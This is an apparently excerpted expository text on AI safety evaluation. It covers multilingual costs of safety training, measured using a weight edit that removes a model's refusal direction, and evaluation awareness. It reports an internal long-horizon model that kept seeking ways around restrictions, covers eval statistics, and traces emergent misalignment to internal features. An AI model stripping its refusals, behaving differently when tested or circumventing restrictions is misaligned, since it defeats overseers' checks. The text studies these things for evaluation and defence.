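Safety training can also make a model less useful, for instance by leading it to refuse harmless requests. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tested whether this loss of usefulness is greater outside English. A safety-trained model may give worse answers in Thai than in English because it is weaker in Thai, so they compared two versions of each model within each language, one with its safety training intact and one "unaligned" version with its tendency to refuse removed. Both versions should be about equally capable in Thai, so weak Thai cannot explain a difference in the quality of their answers.

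To make the unaligned version, a researcher first finds the direction in a model's activations that best distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, much as one would build a steering vector. The researcher then edits the weights so that the model can no longer write anything along that direction:

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

Here W is a weight matrix that feeds into the model's running activations, and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The edit needs no further training, so no new training data can affect the comparison.

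Yoon and colleagues gave both versions harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). They took 100 requests from each of three test sets and translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. A language model, GPT-5-mini, judged which version's reply was more helpful. The cost in language L is the rate at which the unaligned version wins:

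cost(L) = P(unaligned reply preferred | language L)

The extra cost is cost(L) − cost(English). Averaged over the test sets and the five other languages, the results are:

| Model | Cost in English | Cost in the other languages | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 points |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 points |
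| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 points |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that non-English users consistently face a larger penalty, but their figures support this in only two of the four models. Llama shows almost no difference, and in Qwen3 the penalty is larger for English speakers. On average, the penalty is about 5 points larger for non-English users, but this average isn't representative of any of the four models.

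"Cost" is also a misleading name for some of these numbers. A rate below 50% means the judge preferred the safety-trained version overall, as it did for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 in every language. In those models, safety-trained replies beat unaligned ones by a wider margin in English than in other languages. That is still unequal treatment, but it isn't evidence that safety training made the replies worse. Part of that margin may come from damage done by the weight edit. On a set of ordinary multilingual tasks, the edited Gemma-3 scored 2.5 points lower than the original in English and 3 to 5 points lower in the other languages.

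Damage from the edit cancels out of the gap between languages only if it is similar in each one. Yoon and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison on everyday requests that should not trigger any safety behaviour. The gap fell from 10.9 points to −0.1 in Qwen2.5 and from 19.3 to 6.2 in Gemma-3, so roughly a third of Gemma-3's gap seems unrelated to safety. Judges may also favour longer replies. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of replies of similar length, the original gaps shrank to 13.3 points in Gemma-3 and 8.0 in Qwen2.5.

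The reason for the loss of helpfulness varies with the type of request. On the test set closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe, differences in helpfulness largely followed differences in how often the two versions refused. On the other two sets, refusal rates were much closer, and the judge's preferences depended mostly on which reply was more complete and easier to act on. Counting only refusals would have missed most of the difference on those two sets.

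Yoon and colleagues also made a pair of models without weight editing. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base twice on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, adding 20,000 English safety examples to one run and 20,000 ordinary examples to the other. The penalty from safety training was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. The larger Qwen3 model also had a higher penalty in English. This supports the weight-editing method, but only in the model family where the penalty is higher in English. It doesn't confirm the positive gaps in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5.

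Yoon and colleagues' explanation for Qwen3 is that its safety training doesn't take effect outside English, so it neither protects users nor gets in their way. Their tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training) give this little support. The safety-trained Qwen3 gave unsafe replies 6.7% of the time in English, 3.5% in Chinese, 6.7% in Thai, 7.0% in Arabic, 7.9% in Vietnamese and 10.2% in Korean. The edited version gave them at least 75% of the time in every language. Qwen3's result also seems to depend on whether its step-by-step reasoning is switched on. The −10.3 comes from runs with reasoning off, while a fuller table, apparently from runs with reasoning on, gives an average extra penalty of about −1.

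The gap in protection between languages was clearest in Llama, whose safety-trained version gave unsafe replies 7.9% of the time in English and between 12.7% and 16.2% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean. But in all four models and all six languages, the safety-trained version was safer than the edited one. The extra loss of usefulness, by contrast, was positive in some models and negative in others.

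### When a model recognises a test

Evaluators can usually see which language is being used and can test each language separately. It is harder for them to observe evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make a technique look more effective than it is.

Suppose a model breaks a rule at rate r₁ when it recognises a test and at rate r₀ when it doesn't, and that it recognises a share a of the tests. The evaluator then measures

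rate in testing = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

In an invented example, a model breaks a rule 2% of the time when it recognises a test (r₁) and 10% of the time when it doesn't (r₀). Before training, it recognises 20% of tests, so the evaluator measures a violation rate of 8.4%. Training leaves r₁ and r₀ unchanged but raises the share of tests the model recognises to 80%, and the measured rate falls to 3.6%. The training appears to have prevented more than half of the violations, but in real use the model still breaks the rule 10% of the time, provided it doesn't mistake its work for a test.

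The instruction-tuned model described earlier refused more often when a request was presented as part of an evaluation, which is evidence that models can respond to an evaluation setting. The measured rise in its odds of refusal would take a refusal rate of 50% under neutral wording to about 62%. The base model showed no such change, so instruction tuning may have created the sensitivity, although the two models could differ in other ways. An announced evaluation is also easier to recognize than an unannounced one, which a model would have to infer from hints.

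Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test does not reliably solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. The technique being evaluated also changes which runs remain. If training makes a model better at recognising tests, the tests it still fails to recognise may be the most realistic ones. Comparing results on those tests with results on a broader set from before training would mix the effect of the technique with the effect of changing the tests.

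An evaluator can avoid this selection with a counterfactual experiment, which runs the model on the same tasks with and without the technique and varies the cues that suggest a test in both cases. If the technique reduces violations equally with strong and weak cues, awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain the improvement. If the reduction shrinks as the cues weaken, the test result probably overstates the benefit in deployment. The experiment only works if changing the cues changes whether the model recognises a test, without changing how difficult the task is.

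### Behaviour that appears only in long tasks

Tests can also miss a problem because they are too short, even if the model doesn't suspect it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that their pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and paused access. Earlier models had tended to stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

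Long tasks are harder to make safe partly because they give a model more chances to take an unwanted action. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unwanted action at each step, independent of the other steps. It would take at least one such action in about 1% of ten-step tests and 63% of thousand-step tasks. A technique that halved the risk per step would still leave a 39% chance over the longer task. The actual risk may be higher, because OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. A safety instruction that works at the start of a task may therefore have less effect hours later.

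Controls that examine one action at a time can also fail in long tasks, because each action may look acceptable even when the whole sequence does something the user would not have approved. OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session. It also trained the model to retain instructions for longer and built new evaluations from the incidents. According to the company, improvements on these evaluations coincided with safer behaviour in later use.

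To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following weeks. But OpenAI gives no rates, and a replayed run may take a different course from the original, so outsiders can't calculate the size of the effect. OpenAI also introduced the safeguards together, so the replay doesn't show how much each contributed. Evaluations built from past incidents can show whether a known failure has become rarer, but they may miss new kinds of failure in a model that works for longer or has new tools.

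## How is an average effect measured, and how is real variation told from noise?

Differences between languages or models are worth acting on only if they would appear again in new runs. The reversal Fukui found in Japanese came from 15 runs per condition and shrank when Fukui repeated the comparison, as chance findings tend to do. An evaluator guards against chance findings mainly when designing the experiment, by choosing what to test, pairing the runs and counting related results correctly. A statistical model then separates the average effect from the real variation around it.

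### Choosing what to average over

The evaluator first states the target population, which is the set of models, prompts and settings the average should apply to. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that a test's questions are a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. The test score then estimates the score over that population, and its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) depends on how many questions the test contains. Researchers rarely draw safety prompts at random, so this assumption is more plausible for a narrow population, such as English requests for malware, than for "harmful requests" in general.

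Models raise the same issue. A developer who runs three models and will never use the technique on another needs only the three separate effects. If the developer wants to know about a fourth model, the first three become a sample, and the chance involved in picking them is a source of error.

Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, measured how large this kind of error can be. They reanalysed 73 datasets from 46 randomised trials, mostly in education, economics and health, and estimated a separate effect for each question on the test or survey used. The standard error of the average effect then follows from

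SE² = SE₀² + σ²/I

where SE₀ is the standard error if every question responded equally, σ is the standard deviation of the effects across questions, and I is the number of questions. In the most extreme dataset, allowing for σ made the standard error more than four times as large. Recruiting more people reduces only SE₀. Similarly, an evaluator who runs the same 50 prompts a thousand times each will know a great deal about those 50 and little about the rest of the population.

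The population also determines how much weight each context gets in the average. Suppose a technique lowers the rate of a bad behaviour by 20 points in English and raises it by 10 points in Japanese. A test with equal numbers of prompts in each language gives an average effect of −5 points. If 90% of real use is in English and the rest is in Japanese, the average effect in real use is −17 points. An evaluator who knows the real mix can reweight the test results to match it.

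### Running both conditions on the same prompts

Some prompts provoke bad behaviour far more often than others. If the runs with the technique used different prompts from the runs without it, an unlucky draw of difficult prompts in one condition could look like an effect. Running both conditions on the same prompts and averaging the differences removes this problem. The variance of the average difference over n prompts is

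Var = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

where A and B are the scores in the two conditions. The covariance is large when the same prompts are difficult in both. For two different models whose scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this term cuts the variance by half at no cost. The saving should usually be larger for one model with and without a technique, because the two conditions have more in common.

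Randomness in the replies adds more noise, which sampling several answers per question can reduce. Miller considers a test scored right or wrong, with question difficulty spread evenly from trivial to impossible. Compared with one answer per question, two answers lower the variance of the score by a third and four lower it by half. Extra answers can't lower it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions and can only be reduced by adding questions.

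Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to remove the randomness. Temperature controls how often a model picks its less likely words. At temperature zero, a model always gets a true-or-false question right if it would otherwise have done so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it would have been right 40% of the time. In his example, this triples the variance between questions. Evaluators would also be testing a model that behaves differently from the one in use. When the answer is a single token, they can instead measure its probability directly, as the steering studies did with logits.

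Miller also gives a formula for planning the number of questions:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² is the variance of the true differences between questions, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances due to random replies, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of replies per question. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₁ + z₂ is about 2.8. With ω² = 1/9 and no randomness in the replies, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. In another example, with 198 questions, raising the number of replies per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5.

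### Counting related prompts once

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Twenty paraphrases of one dangerous request are not independent, because a technique that works on one will probably work on the others. Clustered standard errors correct for this by measuring how closely results agree within each group of related questions. Miller describes the correction as a sliding scale, from counting the whole group as one observation when its results always agree to counting every question in full when they are unrelated.

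Accounting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. In results from Anthropic's models, it became 1.9 times as large on MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it became three times as large, so an evaluator who ignored clustering would think the score was three times as precise as it was.

When a safety technique is tested on several models, the standard errors need to be clustered by both prompt and model, because one unusual prompt or model can shift every result that involves it. A study may therefore collect hundreds of thousands of replies and still measure an average over models imprecisely.

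### A worked example with six models

Suppose an evaluator has done all this for a technique in six models. It changes the rate of a bad behaviour by −30, −25, −20, −15, −10 and +4 percentage points, and each of these estimates has a standard error of 3. A random-effects model describes them as

effectᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

where μ is the average effect in the population of models, uᵢ is the real departure of model i from that average, and eᵢ is measurement error. Statisticians write τ for the standard deviation of uᵢ. It measures how much true effects vary between models, and is different from τᵢ with a subscript, which earlier stood for the effect on one unit.

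The average of the six effects is −16. Their standard deviation is 12.1, so the standard error of the average is 12.1/√6, or 4.9. With only six models, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.57 standard errors each way, based on the t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, instead of the 1.96 used for large samples. The interval runs from −28.7 to −3.3, entirely below zero, so the technique helps on average.

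To find τ, the evaluator subtracts the part of the spread that noise would produce. The variance of the six estimates is 146, and measurement error contributes 3² = 9. That leaves 137, so τ is about 11.7. A statistic called Cochran's Q tests whether noise alone could explain the spread:

Q = Σ (effectᵢ − average)² / SE² = 730/9 ≈ 81

If all six models had the same true effect, Q would average 5 and exceed 11 about one time in twenty, so a value of 81 is overwhelming evidence that the true effect differs between models.

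The confidence interval describes the average, but a developer about to apply the technique to a seventh model needs a prediction interval, which also allows for that model's own departure from the average:

−16 ± 2.57 × √(4.9² + 11.7²) = −49 to +17

This interval includes zero, so the evidence doesn't exclude harm in the next comparable model. If true effects follow a bell curve, the same calculation gives about a 13% chance that the technique would make the next model worse. Gilbert and colleagues found a similar pattern in a dataset simulated from antidepressant trials. The drugs clearly reduced depression on average, but the prediction interval for an untested symptom included some worsening.

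Measuring the six models perfectly would lower the standard error of the average only from 4.9 to 4.8, because nearly all of that error comes from differences between models. Testing enough additional models would shrink the confidence interval to almost nothing, but if τ stayed at 11.7, the prediction interval would still run from about −39 to +7. Narrowing it further would require finding out why the models differ.

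Six models also give only a rough estimate of τ. The observed Q is compatible with values from about 7 to 29. *Precision Mental Health* (2025), which predicts the effects of depression treatments in new settings, allows for this uncertainty by using two fewer degrees of freedom than the number of trials. Doing the same with six models leaves 4 degrees of freedom and changes the prediction interval to −51 to +19.

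Newer methods account for the uncertainty in τ throughout the calculation. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) describes one that draws many plausible values of τ² from the distribution of Q, an average effect to go with each, and then a future effect from each pair. The middle 95% of those future effects forms the prediction interval. In the paper's simulations, these intervals captured the true future effect at least as often as those from existing methods, and were usually only a little wider.

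All of these intervals treat the six models as independent, which is unlikely if some of them come from the same family. Related models may share training data, architecture and methods, so once a technique has worked in one model, seeing it work in a sibling adds less evidence. Suppose the six are really three families of two, with average effects of −27.5, −17.5 and −3. If we treat each family as one observation, the average stays at −16, but its confidence interval now runs from about −47 to +15, so the technique no longer clearly helps even on average. This is the cautious end of Miller's sliding scale. If siblings respond quite differently, the right interval is closer to the original.

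### When noise looks like variation

If each of the same six estimates had a standard error of 12 instead of 3, noise alone would be expected to produce a variance of 144, almost exactly the 146 observed, so the spread would be little evidence of real variation.

| | Standard error 3 | Standard error 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | −16 | −16 |
| 95% confidence interval | −28.7 to −3.3 | −28.7 to −3.3 |
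| Cochran's Q (5 expected from noise) | 81 | 5 |
| Estimate of τ | 11.7 | 1.4 |
| 95% range for τ | 7 to 29 | 0 to 27 |
| 95% prediction interval | −49 to +17 | −29 to −3 |

In the noisier study, the +4 is not evidence that the technique harmed any model. But the reassuring prediction interval in the last row is also misleading, because it is calculated as if τ were nearly certain to be 1.4, when the data are compatible with any τ up to 27. The technique looks safer in the noisier study only because that study is too imprecise to detect variation. In *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, Kronthaler and Held (2025) found in simulations that intervals that ignore uncertainty about heterogeneity typically contain the future effect less often than they should.

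Noise is a bigger problem for individual prompts, where evaluators usually have few samples. With 30 samples per condition and a rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference on one prompt is √(2 × 0.25/30), or about 13 points. If a technique lowers the rate from 50% to 40% on every prompt, nearly one prompt in five will still appear to get worse. Lowering the standard error for a single prompt to 3 points would take about 560 samples per condition.

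A simple check is to rerun the prompts that appeared to get worse, using fresh samples. If the reversals were noise, these prompts will improve by about 10 points on average, like the others. If the technique really harms them, most will get worse again. The evaluator must leave the original samples out of this check, because choosing the worst-looking prompts also selects the unluckiest samples.

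With many noisy estimates, an evaluator can also combine each one with the overall average. This is called partial pooling. In its simplest form,

adjusted effectᵢ = average + [τ² / (τ² + SE²)] × (effectᵢ − average)

With a standard error of 3, the fraction in brackets is 0.94, and the estimate of +4 becomes +2.8. With a standard error of 12, the fraction is close to zero, and the same estimate becomes −15.7. The less precise a model's own result is, the less weight it gets. This is a drawback for safety work, because a noisy estimate of a real reversal will move towards the favourable average and may no longer show the reversal. A large adjustment is a reason to collect more data on that model before relying on the technique there.

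*HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute, extends partial pooling to whole evaluations. It fits one statistical model to all the levels of the data at once, with replies grouped within questions, questions within topics, and topics within broader domains. It can include differences between model families as another level. The method is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior (which values were plausible beforehand) to produce a range of plausible values for every quantity. Luettgau and colleagues say it remains stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, which matters because one agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

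According to the AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary, the method found much the same differences as ordinary t-tests when researchers compared two models across several topics. It was more useful when topics had very different numbers of questions, or when models always solved some tasks and never solved others. With only six models, the choice of prior for τ would also noticeably affect the prediction interval, so an evaluator should report results under several priors. Luettgau and colleagues are too generous in treating complete overlap between two intervals as support for equivalence, because two very imprecise estimates can overlap completely even when the true values differ.

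Official guidance in the United States now includes similar methods. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the national standards institute NIST, uses mixed models to split the variance of test results into its sources and to estimate the difficulty of each question. But *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a count in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. It also argues against error bars of one standard error, which Miller recommends reporting, because readers draw overconfident conclusions from them. In the six-model example, such a bar would run from about −21 to −11, while the confidence interval runs from −28.7 to −3.3.

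### Floors, judges and training runs

Real differences between estimates can still mislead if they come from the measurement rather than the technique. A common cause is a floor, since a rate that starts near zero has little room to fall. Suppose a technique halves the odds of a bad behaviour in every model. The rate falls from 50% to 33% in one model, from 10% to 5% in another and from 2% to 1% in a third. The effects are −17, −5 and −1 points, although the proportional change in odds is the same. Gilbert and colleagues call such variation a statistical artefact. The difference in points still matters to a developer deciding whether the benefit outweighs the drawbacks, so evaluators should report the effect in both points and odds. A floor can shrink an effect but cannot reverse it, so it wouldn't explain the +4 in the six-model example.

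*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) gives a real case, although it studies models' reports about themselves and not a safety technique. Szeider gave four models an impossible task and a tool that did nothing, but whose description mentioned restoring a neutral state. Each model rated its own strain from 1 to 7 with every action. After using the tool, three of the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.38 to 1.52 points, but GPT-5.1 lowered its ratings by only 0.38. Szeider attributes the smaller fall to a floor effect, meaning that GPT-5.1's ratings had little room to fall. They averaged 2.08 before it used the tool, compared with 4.00 to 4.66 for the other models.

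The numbers mostly support this. GPT-5.1's rating fell by about 35% of the distance to the bottom of the scale, and the other models' ratings fell by 38% to 51%. But another of Szeider's experiments suggests that the models also differ in a way the floor doesn't explain. When the tool had a neutral description and only its reply was reassuring, the other three models' ratings fell but GPT-5.1's did not. GPT-5.1's ratings did fall in the main experiment, so the floor probably isn't the only reason they didn't fall in this one.

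Differences between prompts can also look like differences between models. Suppose a technique prevents harmful replies only to obviously dangerous requests. A poorly trained model answers many of these, so its score improves a lot, while a well-trained model already refuses them, so its score barely changes. An evaluator who sees only total scores might conclude that the technique suits poorly trained models. Gilbert and colleagues show that two very different patterns can produce nearly identical totals, and that results for individual questions can distinguish them.

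The judge that labels the replies, often another language model, adds errors of its own. If it flags a share s of the bad replies and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, then

measured effect = (s − f) × true effect

provided the judge is equally accurate with and without the technique. A judge with s = 90% and f = 10% would report a true change of −20 points as −16. If the judge were less accurate on another model's style of writing, the same true change might appear as −10, and the evaluator would see variation between models that does not exist.

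A technique that changes how replies look can cause a worse error. Suppose it makes a model open every reply with an apology but leaves the true rate of bad replies at 40%. If the apologies lower s from 90% to 70%, the measured rate falls from 42% to 34% even though the technique prevented no bad replies.

High overall agreement with people doesn't rule this out. In the comparison of training methods described earlier, the judge's safety verdicts differed from those of human annotators in 1.6% of the cases checked. That is four times the lowest false acceptance rate in the study, 0.4%, so small differences between the best methods could come from the judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics directly on a judge's raw scores and offers a correction called prediction-powered inference. People label a random subset of the replies,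 and the evaluator measures the judge's average error on that subset and adjusts the full results for it. If the evaluator is comparing conditions, the subset should include replies from every model, both with and without the technique. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a statistical framework for assessing a judge's reliability and answering the main research question in the same analysis.

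When a technique involves training, its effect can also vary with the random seed, a number that sets the order of the examples and other chance choices in each run. If the evaluator trains each model only once, τ combines differences between models with differences between runs. Suppose the standard deviation between runs were 8 points in the six-model example. Training runs would then account for 64 of the variance of 137, leaving 73 for the models, so the real standard deviation between models would be 8.5 instead of 11.7. The +4 might have been an unlucky run, which the developer could fix by training again. To separate the two sources, the evaluator needs to train at least some of the models, and ideally all of them, two or more times.

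### What an average supports

Many statisticians are wary of average effects because when an effect varies a lot, the variation may be more important than the average. An average is also easy to misread. A technique that lowers a bad behaviour by 2 points on average sounds weak, but it might lower it by 20 points in one model out of ten and do nothing in the other nine. A developer who could identify that model would benefit greatly from the technique.

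The average effect is still the right measure when one decision covers every case. If a developer must switch a technique on or off for all users, and every bad reply counts the same, the average effect weighted by real use gives the total change in harm. Variation between prompts doesn't affect that total, but it matters if the developer can apply the technique selectively or if the people harmed are not the people who benefit.

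A technique's effects might also differ so much that the average describes none of them. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each model played against a copy of itself, for 10,000 games in total. The study multiplied all the payoffs by constants from 0.01 to 1,000, which should not matter to a player who cares only about the payoffs.

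Cooperation changed with the payoffs in every model, often in opposite directions from one model to another. The gap between the highest and lowest cooperation rates ranged from 8 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64 points in Grok 4.20. When the five models' rates were averaged into a pooled curve, the gap was 15 points. Han and colleagues say the pooled curve describes "an artificial average agent that no real model resembles". Six of the ten pairs of models had negatively correlated curves, which supports their claim. But they overstate how much pooling hides, because the median gap within a model was 19 points, only 4 more than in the pooled curve, and two models varied less than the pooled curve.

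The gap between the highest and lowest values can't be negative, so noise alone would usually make it positive. To allow for this, Han and colleagues shuffled the payoff labels among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. In every model, the real gap was larger than almost all of the gaps from shuffled labels.

Another part of the study is closer to a safety technique. A line in each prompt told the model either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. At the eight larger payoff scales, being told it was cooperative changed a model's cooperation rate by these amounts, compared with being told it was selfish:

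| Model | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −68 |

The average effect is −11 points, which is not close to the effect in any of the five models. Each estimate is precise to within about 3 points, so noise explains almost none of the spread. A prediction interval for a sixth model, calculated as in the earlier example, would cover every possible effect from −100 to +100. A developer can't predict even the direction of the effect in another model from these five results and would have to test that model directly.

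### Failures too rare to average

Some of the most serious failures may be so rare that a test contains none. The usual formula for the standard error then gives zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the failure never happens. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that formulas of this kind, which rely on the central limit theorem, usually understate uncertainty greatly on small tests.

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent trials is exactly (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a test with no failures puts a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. A model that fails on average once in every 1,000 requests would still show no failures in more than a third of such tests, and with a million requests a day it would fail about 1,000 times daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three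 million trials without a failure.

The bound is weaker still if the trials are related. Suppose the 1,000 trials are 50 prompts sampled 20 times each, and each prompt either always or never triggers the failure. The evaluator then has only 50 independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 6%. The bound also applies only to conditions like those of the test, so it is weak evidence about real use if the model detects that it is being tested.

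Measuring a technique's effect on the rate of rare failures is harder than putting a bound on that rate. With the error rates used earlier, an evaluator would need about 470,000 independent runs in each condition to detect a fall from one failure in 10,000 to one in 20,000. A developer could afford that many runs for short automated exchanges, but probably not for tasks that cost hundreds of dollars each.

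## How does mechanistic analysis explain a single case?

When a failure is too rare to measure as an average, a researcher with a few examples of it can still look inside the model for a cause. The researcher compares a case that shows the behaviour with a similar one that doesn't, finds internal components that differ between them, estimates how much each contributes to the behaviour, and removes or amplifies the most likely causes. Controls then help rule out the possibility that any comparable disturbance would have had the same effect. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) applied this approach to emergent misalignment.

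Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on a narrow set of bad examples makes the model behave badly on unrelated topics. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 20% of the time, up from 0%. Some replies included the claim that AI should enslave humans.

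### Choosing what to compare

The comparison case determines which explanations the analysis can rule out. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned some copies of the model on secure code, and others on the same insecure code but with a user who had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Neither version became misaligned in a similar way, so training on code, even insecure code, is not enough to explain the change. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) similarly compares the internals of a misaligned model with those of a model fine-tuned on harmless data about the same subject, so that changes due only to the subject cancel out.

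Dupré la Tour and Mossing built on an earlier method that compares a model before and after fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations at a middle layer into 2.1 million components. They measured each component's average activation on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 with the largest increases.

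They then used the direction of each of the 1,000 components as a steering vector in the original model, and had another model grade the replies. For the 40 components with the strongest effects, they tried 15 steering strengths and used the highest that kept incoherent replies to 10% or less. This left ten components. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

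The first step is weak because a component can change a lot without causing the behaviour. For example, fine-tuning on health advice might raise the activity of a component for medical vocabulary. If the real cause changes too little to make the shortlist, it is never tested by steering. *MoRFI* (2026), which steers fine-tuned models to improve their accuracy, provides evidence of this problem. Five of the twelve components it highlights were missing from a shortlist based on activation differences, and most of the top components found only by the shortlist did not improve accuracy. The earlier method also needs two closely related models, one with the behaviour and one without, which an investigator may not have.

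### Estimating what each component contributed

Dupre la Tour and Mossing replaced the first step with attribution, which needs only the misaligned model. They used a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They chose prompts that it sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and collected 35 pairs of replies, with both replies in each pair answering the same prompt.

The direct way to measure a component's contribution is to set it to its average level over many prompts and see how much less probable the misaligned reply becomes. Doing this separately for about two million components would be too expensive. Attribution estimates the result of every removal from the slope of the loss, a number that falls as the reply becomes more probable:

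δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activations at one token of the prompt, ā is their average over many prompts, and d is the component's direction. The gradient g is the rate at which the loss changes as the activations change. The first factor, −(g · d), therefore measures how strongly the component favours this reply, and the second measures how far the component is above its usual level. These invented numbers show how the two combine:

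| Component | How strongly it favours the reply | Level above average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| R | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the loss is the negative logarithm of the reply's probability, returning P to its average level would nearly halve that probability. Q is far more active than usual, so a ranking by activation might select it, but it has no influence on this reply. Amplifying R would make the reply much more likely, but R is at its usual level, so it gets no credit here. Dupre la Tour and Mossing stress this difference between components that could cause a reply and those that did.

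Dupre la Tour and Mossing average δ over the tokens of the prompt, then subtract the aligned reply's value from the misaligned reply's. The model processes the prompt before it writes anything, so its activations on the prompt are identical for both replies, and the whole difference in attribution comes from the gradients. If a component makes both replies more likely, perhaps because it concerns their shared topic, the subtraction largely cancels its attribution. The researchers then average the differences over the 35 pairs and keep the 100 components with the highest scores.

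Attribution treats a component's effect as a straight line, so it can miss a component whose effect has levelled off. The slope there is close to zero, although removing the component completely might change the reply a great deal. Attribution estimates what made the misaligned reply more probable, but it can't explain why the model gave that reply on one run and the aligned reply on another, because that depended on random sampling.

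### Removing and amplifying the components

Attribution only estimates the effect of removing a component, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing also tested each of the 100 components by steering. They suppressed the component in the misaligned model to see whether misalignment fell, and amplified it in a separate, aligned model to see whether misalignment rose. GPT-5 graded the replies.

Many of the components worked in one direction or the other. More of them worked than of the 100 components with the largest activation differences, and their average effect was larger. The words most closely associated with the leading components included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hacker".

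Dupre la Tour and Mossing repeated the analysis on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, this time with 148 pairs of replies. To their surprise, the same component, which they call the "provocative" feature, had the highest attribution in both studies. Amplifying it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, the largest increase from any component on either list. These are presumably percentage points, at least for misalignment, because the aligned model started with none.

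Amplifying a component in an aligned model shows that it can produce the behaviour. Suppressing it in the misaligned model gives better evidence that it contributed to the behaviour there, but steering can do more than undo the effects of fine-tuning. In MoRFI's experiments, the best steering strengths pushed components well past their levels before fine-tuning. An improvement from steering therefore doesn't establish that the component's raised level caused the problem.

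*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) selects only components that pass both tests, meaning that steering them causes misalignment in the original model and reduces it in the misaligned one. During fine-tuning, it penalises the model whenever one of 20 selected components moves further in the harmful direction than it did in the original model. Penalising random components, or components chosen only for their change in activation, reduced misalignment less or not at all, which suggests that testing each component by steering is worth the extra work.

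### Checking controls and side effects

Steering a model hard enough will disrupt almost any behaviour, so a change in behaviour means little without a comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the effects of their components with the typical effects of random components from the same autoencoder. A component whose effect clearly exceeds the typical range matters more than most, but it may still not be specific to misalignment.

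Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, examined how much such controls can establish. They compared a steering vector for reducing flattery and false agreement in Qwen3-14B with 320 random directions. They scaled the vector and the random directions to change the model's output on neutral prompts by about the same amount. None of the random directions matched the vector's average effect. But random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to the vector, so outperforming them is a fairly easy test.

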